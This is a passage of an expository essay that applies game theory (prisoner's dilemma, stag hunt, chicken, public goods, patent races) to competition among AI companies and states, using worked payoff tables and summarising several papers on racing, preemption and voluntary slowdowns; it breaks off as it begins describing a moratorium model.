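# Cooperation and Defection Among First Movers in Multipolar Competition

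## The games and terms behind the problem

Multipolar competition is a contest among several independent actors, none of which can dictate to the rest. An actor that slows down or takes more care may lose ground to rivals that do not, even when all would prefer that everyone took more care. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, described themselves as being in this position. Both companies endorsed a call for tools to slow AI development, and staff at both signed its warning about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

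The call, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures from employees of AI companies when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wanted the US government to support international work on such tools, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company slowing alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies wanted a neutral party that could check a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that this pressure risked a race to the bottom on safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the problem its name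 from game theory. Calling it a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about what each company would gain or lose, which the petition cannot establish because it is evidence only of what its signers believe. Several different games produce the same complaint, and they require different remedies.

Restraint means moving more slowly, or doing more safety work, than would maximise one's own chance of winning. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work keeps up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), distinguishes pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies continue training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. Defection means taking an action that benefits the actor but leaves the group worse off, or breaking an agreement to hold back.

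### Three meanings of "first mover"

In business writing, the first mover is usually the leader, and the competitors behind it are laggards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists what a lead can bring: patents or secrets that keep a product ahead, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. A laggard can build on the leader's research, learn from how the market received the leader's product, and wait until regulations are clearer. The paper concedes that these advantages may outweigh the benefits of being first, and presents its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a company that cares about safety can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices if it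 leads than if it lags, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

"First mover" can also mean the first to hold back. In late November 2026, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. (Pre-training is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.)

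A first mover can also be the first party to bind itself to a course of action. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for anyone else to act. The further steps in his plan required other parties to act too. Companies in democracies would agree on limits, and then governments would coordinate with each other.

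One company can be all of these at once, but it doesn't have to be. A laggard can be the first to hold back. A company can postpone a training run without binding itself to anything, since it can still start the run next week. A binding commitment removes that option, and whether giving up an option benefits the company depends on the game.

### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is a number for how much an actor values an outcome, all things considered. It need not represent money or selfish interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, even noble ones, can each end up with less of what they wanted.

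Two companies, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Askell and colleagues define cooperating as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defecting as letting that investment drop. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the two-way choice is a simplification, because real safety spending comes in degrees, a company may defect unintentionally by failing to foresee a danger, and rivals may disagree about whether it has kept its word.

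Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, goes to a company that defects alone. R, the reward, goes to each company when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect, and S, the "sucker's" payoff, goes to a company that cooperates alone. In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
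| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the choice that earns A the most, given what B does. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response either way, so it dominates cooperation, and by symmetry the same holds for B. Both defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

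Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Either company would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The argument does not depend on suspicion, since A needs to know only its own payoffs. Even a sincere promise from B to cooperate does not give A a reason to cooperate, because it only raises what A can expect to earn by defecting from 1 to 5.

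The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game interested Flood and Dresher because it seemed to be a counterexample to the idea that a game's equilibrium is its natural solution.

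### The stag hunt and chicken

Small changes in the order of the payoffs produce quite different problems. Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that cooperating together earns 5 and defecting alone earns 3, gives a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
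| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying whatever B does. The game has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and both companies prefer the first. They can still both defect simply because each expects the other to.

If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns A 5p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above one third. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, hunting stag together is worth 4, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter should then go after the stag only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either would take the hare, which makes hare hunting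 the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In general, defection is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S. With the numbers in the table, 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0, so cooperation is risk-dominant.

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives the game of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The usual example is two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

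| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A does best to do the opposite of B. Unlike in the stag hunt, greater confidence that B will cooperate gives A more reason to defect, and A should cooperate only if it puts the chance of B cooperating below one third. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one company yields and the other does not, and each company prefers the one where its rival yields. In the third, each company cooperates at random with a probability of one third, so both defect and crash four times in nine.

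What happens to a company that binds itself first depends on which of the three games it is playing. Suppose A irrevocably commits to cooperation before B chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, B defects and A gets 0. In the stag hunt, B cooperates and A gets 5. In chicken, B defects and A gets 1, but A could have gotten 5 by committing to defection, because B would then have cooperated.

### Free riding, and more than two competitors

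A public good, such as safety research that any company can copy, benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. Free riding means enjoying such a good without contributing. In the standard public goods game, each player has an endowment and can keep it or contribute it. Contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all players. If five companies have 10 units each and the factor is 3, a contribution of 10 becomes 30, of which 6 comes back to the contributor. Each company therefore loses a net 4 by contributing, whatever the others do, so a company that considers only its own payoff keeps its 10. If all five contribute, each ends with 30, but a lone free rider among four contributors ends with 34. If none of them contributes, each ends with 10.

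This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and if the factor stays fixed, adding players makes it worse. With ten companies, a contributor gets back only 3 of the 10 units it puts in. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Brennan and Brooks disagree. They argue that each extra contribution is worth less when there is already plenty of the good, so the temptation to free ride depends on the number of cooperators, growing as more cooperate, and not on the number of players.

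With more than two competitors, one defector does not necessarily leave the others worse off than if everyone had defected. In the five-company example, the four contributors with a free rider among them still have 24 each, far more than the 10 they would have had if nobody contributed. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a worse case, which he illustrated with disarmament. A lone holdout can subjugate everyone who disarmed, and so leave them worse off than if nobody had. The two-player prisoner's dilemma is always of this worse kind, because S is below P. With many players, the result depends largely on whether the defector merely saves itself some money or takes the whole prize.

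Some goods are also lumpy, meaning that a measure works only once a certain number of competitors adopt it. A company whose participation would bring the total to that number has a self-interested reason to join. A company that cannot see how many others will join may decide that its effort will be either futile or unnecessary, and stay out.

When success requires everyone to cooperate, players need more confidence in each rival as the number of rivals grows. In a larger version of the stag hunt above, a cooperator earns 5 if all the others cooperate and 0 if even one does not, while a defector earns 3 or 1 in the same two situations. Cooperating is the better choice only if the chance that *all* the others cooperate exceeds one third, the same threshold as with one rival. If rivals decide independently, each must be more than about 76% likely to cooperate when there are four, and more than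 about 89% likely when there are nine.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues use the two-by-two game to find what makes cooperation between AI developers easier. Their rule is that a company should cooperate when doing so has the higher expected payoff:

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Every term in this inequality is something that could change, which yields five conditions.

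| Condition | What it means | Where it enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will cooperate | Higher p, a belief about the rival |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Higher R |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Higher S |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | Lower T |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | Lower P |

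According to the paper, customers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside and reduce exposure. Liability for harm and fines for neglecting safety reduce the advantage of defecting alone and make mutual defection more costly.

The conditions have different effects, as changing the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma shows. Exposure there is P − S, or 1, and advantage is T − R, or 2. Cutting T from 5 to 2, or raising R from 3 to 6, removes advantage and turns the game into a stag hunt, where cooperation can hold if the companies expect it of each other. Raising S from 0 to 2, or lowering P from 1 to −1, removes exposure instead and turns the game into chicken, where one company still hopes to exploit the other's caution. Cooperation is the best response to either move only when both exposure and advantage are gone, for instance when T and S are both 2.

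The effect of trust depends on the game. In the stag hunt, more trust makes cooperation more likely. Askell and colleagues note that in games like chicken it can do the reverse, since a company that is sure its rival will yield has good reason to press on. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here, defection beats cooperation by 1 + p, where p is the probability A assigns to B cooperating. The gap therefore widens from 1 to 2 as A grows more certain that B will cooperate, and reassuring A about B's intentions won't lead A to cooperate unless something also changes the payoffs.

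For games in which company A moves first and company B sees the move before replying, the paper redefines trust as A's confidence that B will match its move, cooperating if A cooperates and defecting if A defects. If A puts both chances at 80%, cooperating earns it 2.4 on average and defecting earns 1.8, even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The break-even point is five in seven, about 71%. But if the game ends with B's reply, B earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by matching, so A needs some reason to expect a match, such as the prospect that the two will meet again.

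## Why a prize for arriving first wears down safety

A prize for finishing first can by itself create the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a prize worth 100, and either can hurry by skipping safety work. A company that hurries alone raises its chance of winning to 60% but also creates a 15% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If both hurry, their chances are equal again, and the prize survives with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

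| Race for a prize | B takes care | B hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 34, 51 |
| A hurries | 51, 34 | 36, 36 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end with 36 instead of 50. When A hurries alone, B loses 16. Of that, 7.5 is B's half of the expected damage, and the other 8.5 is expected prize money that moves from B to A. A also bears 7.5 of the damage but gains the 8.5, so it comes out 1 ahead.

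Competition for the prize, or the contest, rewards a company for taking chances of winning away from its rivals, which does nothing for the companies as a group. A company also ignores the part of the danger it creates that falls on others, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls the hazard externality. In this example, removing the contest would be enough to make A take care. If the companies agreed to split the prize equally whoever won, A would get 42.5 by hurrying alone and 50 by taking care. But if hurrying also saved A 10 in costs, A would hurry even with an equal split, since 52.5 is more than 50, and the companies' joint total would fall from 100 to 95. That loss comes entirely from the hazard externality. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if full-speed development is 75% likely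 to end in catastrophe, and 44% if it is 25% likely to.

### What patent races show about leads

Economists studied this kind of contest in patent races long before anyone applied it to AI. In a patent race, the first firm to make an invention gets the patent and the others get nothing. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) is an early study. Models of these races commonly assume that a firm's research spending determines its rate of discovery. If firms A and B each have a rate of 10% a year, the first discovery comes after five years on average. If A doubles its rate, the average wait falls to three years and four months, and A's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds. The earlier date benefits whoever wants the invention, while A's added chance of winning is only a transfer from B. Because A will pay for that added chance too, spending rises above what the two firms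 would choose together.

Firms may stop racing this hard before anyone wins. Most early models predicted vigorous competition until someone had the patent. But Fudenberg and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a follower should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying ahead, even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Harris and Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

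Uncertainty about the technology makes these results less stark. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

This suggests that a large lead may help safety, since it can discourage the laggard and give the leader time for precautions. Neither firm has that time in a close race. But a laggard that can gamble on leapfrogging the leader has a reason to stay in the race, and skipping precautions is one way to gamble. The patent models cannot show how these effects balance, because the worst outcome they include is wasted money.

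### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added a disaster to the race. Their paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and is the historical starting point for formal models of AI races. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
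2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team's score in the race depends on its capability, weighted by μ, and on how much it skimps on safety. Skimping can raise the score by at most 1, so capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, and skimping mostly decides it when μ is close to zero.

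Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and its staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning yields s on average, and letting another team win yields s(1 − e), so the difference is se. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

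s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

With two teams, a capability weight of 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formula gives s = 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other's, it chooses a safety level of x/2 in equilibrium. A strong team can take more precautions, while a weak team takes fewer because it can win only if its rival is weak as well. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one third.

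If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e before the second team has a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster, whereas a lead of 1 or more makes complete safety possible. Averaged over all the leads that two teams might have, the risk is five twelfths, or about 42%.

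The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Capability weight μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Giving capability more weight or reducing enmity never increases the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a capability weight of 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five.

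Risk in the model is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. The ranking of the other two conditions is less robust. With two teams and both enmity and capability weight set to 0.1, the risk is 94% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if every team knows all the capabilities.

In this model, teams cut corners on safety because they are competing. At maximum enmity, a losing team gets 0 whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so the winner's carelessness leaves its rivals no worse off, although a disaster would badly harm everyone else. At zero enmity, no team has a reason to cut corners.

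The model also reduces the whole race to one choice. The paper lists possible refinements, including vaguer information, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a process that unfolds over time. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft, uses a similar model for a race between two states that differ in technical knowledge and face a trade-off of varying severity between safety and performance.

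### Launching because the rival might

Preemption means moving early only because waiting would let a rival move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released December 2025) models it as a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and gives the player that deployed it an asset worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that does damage *D* to each player, whoever caused it. Safety research raises *π* over time, with diminishing returns. In the simplest version, the player that deploys second gets none of the asset.

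Leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so the condition is V > I/π regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Let π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 100. A player would rather lead than follow once the asset is worth more than 10, but the leader's expected value from deploying is positive only above 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". At V = 20, for example, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20. Both players know that deploying has a negative expected value, but each would still rather deploy than let the other do it. If D doubles to 200, the region extends from 10 to 60.

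A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 60, even with D at 100. Preemption accounts for the gap from 10 to 35, and the hazard externality accounts for the gap from 35 to 60, because a player that looks only at its own expected value ignores the other's loss.

Players have even more reason to rush if they trust their own methods more than their rivals'. Suppose a player thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If V is zero, it expects to lose 30 if the rival deploys and 28 if it deploys its own system, including the cost of 8, so it will still deploy. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The premium grows with D, so the players most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

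The comparison between leading and following assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither player did, each would get 0, which at V = 20 is better than the leader's −12. A player confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion at the RAND Corporation in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. Tan may be right, but the cancellation then applies only to players who no longer expect their rivals to wait. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), high risk rules out perpetual racing when two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance.

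The prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race also depends on what the players learn from it. The prediction holds if they conclude only that a catastrophe would do more harm than they had thought. If they conclude that their systems are less likely to be safe, the threshold I/π rises. Lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, doubles the threshold from 10 to 20.

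Tan acknowledges that the model has only two players, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate and would suffer equally from a catastrophe. He argues that the cancellation would still occur with more players, but leaves the full analysis to later work. The paper also derives only the values at which one option beats another, not the best time to deploy.

The assumption that the follower gets nothing also matters a great deal. If the follower keeps a share S of the asset, the preemption threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). In the example, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 when the follower keeps a quarter, and the suicide region disappears when the follower keeps about 42%. An AI company that can copy the leader's research and win back its customers may well keep some of the asset.

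### When firms wait too long instead

Competition can also make firms hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can launch an AI system now or test it privately and decide next period whether to launch. Launching reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for the harm it is liable for and withdraws the system. A firm that launches a safe system first keeps more than half the market when a rival joins later.

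The table gives one firm's expected payoff over two periods in each of four cases. A safe system earns a total of 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs 100 in liability. The two firms split either amount equally if they launch together. Their systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

| First mover's later market share | Unsafe systems that tests catch | Chance of being unsafe | Both wait | Both launch | Launch alone | Wait while rival launches |
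| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | all | 52% | 24 | 22 | 34.4 | 9.6 |
| 80% | all | 58% | 21 | 13 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| 80% | all | 65% | 17.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 7 |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 6.9 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

When a launch has a 52% chance of being unsafe, each firm does better by launching whatever its rival does, so both launch, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 58% the game is a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues attribute a premature launch in this case to the fear of missing out. At 65% both firms wait.

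In the last row, tests miss a quarter of unsafe systems and being first is worth less. Each firm would like the other to launch, so that it can learn from the result without risking a failure of its own. Waiting is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both wait, even though they would earn more if both launched. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here cooperating means launching.

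Firms are more likely to launch prematurely when the first mover's advantage is large and the danger is moderate. They are more likely to wait and learn from a rival's mistakes when the advantage is small, tests are imprecise, and their systems are similar enough that one system's failure is evidence about the other. When the danger is high enough, no firm launches early, and competition makes no difference. Similarity can also contribute to a race to the bottom, because if similar systems tend to be safe together, a firm that waits is more likely to face an established rival later.

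More danger restrains these firms but not the players in the suicide region, because the models assign the damage differently. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival's system fails, so the loss from failure does not cancel out when the firm compares launching with waiting. Firms can also withdraw an unsafe system and learn from a rival's accident, which describes a faulty product better than a catastrophe that nobody survives. "Too much" waiting is judged against the firms' joint profit, so it is not necessarily bad for the public. If the harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, society does best when neither firm launches early. The model leaves out how much firms spend on making their systems safer, which the paper suggests as a topic for further work.

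### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

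A simpler contest gives some intuition for this. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' combined speed. With two equal firms, going 1% faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% in relative terms. With ten equal firms, it raises the chance by about 0.9%, because rivals account for more of the combined speed. Each of the ten firms also loses less if a disaster destroys the prize, because it had a smaller chance of winning.

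In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to the logic of the suicide region, though the choice here is about resources rather than when to deploy. The school's account also suggests why executives might call for regulation while investing billions in the race. Rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

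In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. If it does, extra resources make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. With fewer firms, they can make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed. Restricting each firm's computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

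## When holding back is in a competitor's own interest

If racing is dangerous enough, a competitor may do better by holding back, even if it cares only about its own payoff. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are denying this, because in that game each competitor does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Whether they are right depends on a few quantities that they seldom state.

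### Four games from one race

Suppose two competitors each choose to race or pause. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If only one races, it wins. If both pause, the prize arrives later but safely, and each can expect half of it. A disaster destroys the prize and costs everyone L. Its probability is e if one competitor races and d if both do. Each competitor's expected payoffs are then:

- both pause: 1/2
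- race alone: (1 − e) − eL
- pause alone: −eL
- both race: (1 − d)/2 − dL

If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when 1/2 ≥ (1 − e) − eL, which simplifies to

e(1 + L) ≥ 1/2.

If the rival races, racing is at least as good as pausing when (1 − d)/2 − dL ≥ −eL, or

(1 − d)/2 ≥ (d − e)L.

If L = 1, a disaster is as bad as winning is good. The first condition then requires e to be at least 25%, and the second requires d to be at most (1 + 2e)/3, which is 40% when e is 10% and about 53% when e is 30%. The same race can be any of four games, depending on which conditions hold.

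| e | d | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.25 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | Pausing dominates |

Whether a competitor benefits from exploiting a rival's pause depends on e, the danger a single racer creates, and whether it benefits from joining a race already under way depends on d − e, the danger a second racer adds. In the chicken row, one racer is fairly safe but two are not, so each competitor wants to be the only racer. In the last row, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does, so neither competitor needs a treaty or trust in the other to hold back.

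If the second racer adds no danger, d equals e and joining the race is always better than holding back. The game can then only be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two of the best-known analyses of the AI race make this assumption, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions.

### When a single racer creates all the danger

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and the first to do so receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, the danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

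Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is less. For example, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Cost c | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
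| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The RAND report gives the condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma but, despite its title, does not conclude that the race is one. It leaves the size of c open.

The report dismisses chicken as unrealistic because, as long as being first is worth more than being second, it would require both that caution make a country more likely to win and that acceleration have a negative cost. But this assumes that the cost, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which the report lists as a limitation. If c were 10 with one country accelerating and 40 with both, the game would be chicken, because each country would get 20 when both accelerated, less than the 30 it could get by keeping to the baseline while the other accelerated.

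In a longer version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country chooses one pace and keeps it, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. With c at 10, both countries can now keep to the baseline if it earns them at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. With c at 30, the baseline becomes unstable if accelerating alone earns a country over 1.1 more per round than the baseline does. The second case seems more worrying, because a country that accelerates alone may well have better products to sell long before anyone has AGI.

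A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic result. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both choose sabotage although cooperation would bring the most growth. Because the paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma, its result is not evidence that the race is one.

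On the other side, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at virtually everything) is so dangerous that it is better described as a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. The distinction matters a great deal to them because they doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

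*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, calculates how much danger would be enough. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gains W at the other side's expense. If the winner loses control, both sides get the "doom" payoff D, which is negative. Only the winner's system matters, so the probability of doom, q, is the same whether one side builds or both do. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W + qD, which falls below 0 once q exceeds

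W/(W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% chance of doom. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay was partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. According to the essay, a 50% threshold would require doom to be no worse than winning is good.

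The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and the essay concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still affects how confident each side must be that the other will pause before it pauses too. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At an 11% chance of doom, just past the threshold, a side should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too. At a 20% chance, it needs to be only 44% sure. If losing is instead five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71% sure at the same 20% chance of doom. Ash's worry is therefore a reason to demand a lot of assurance, but it does not prove that an agreement is impossible.

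In the comments, one reader suggested that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of doom, since the winner might shape the entire future. The reader doubted that politicians think this way, but said a leader might personally hope for a superintelligence that prevents death from old age. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be two thirds. The same reader noted that losing may be tolerable if the rival shares most of one's values. The author agreed that this affects the payoffs but said it does not change the threshold. However, if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides may prefer racing to pausing when doom is very unlikely, and then they face no dilemma.

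Another reader proposed a game in which building superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it. The author answered that pausing would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, but that in the essay's model this is true only when doom is certain. It could be true at lower probabilities of doom if the loser's system could also cause doom.

This last concession may matter most. In the example with four games, suppose each racer's system has an independent chance e of causing disaster, so that d = 1 − (1 − e)². With L = 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if e is below 25% and a stag hunt if e is between 25% and 33%. Above 33%, pausing dominates. With L = 9, the boundaries are 5% and about 5.3%, so there is almost no range in which the competitors would pause only if they trusted each other. But if the loser's system is harmless, they need trust at every level of danger above the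 first boundary.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
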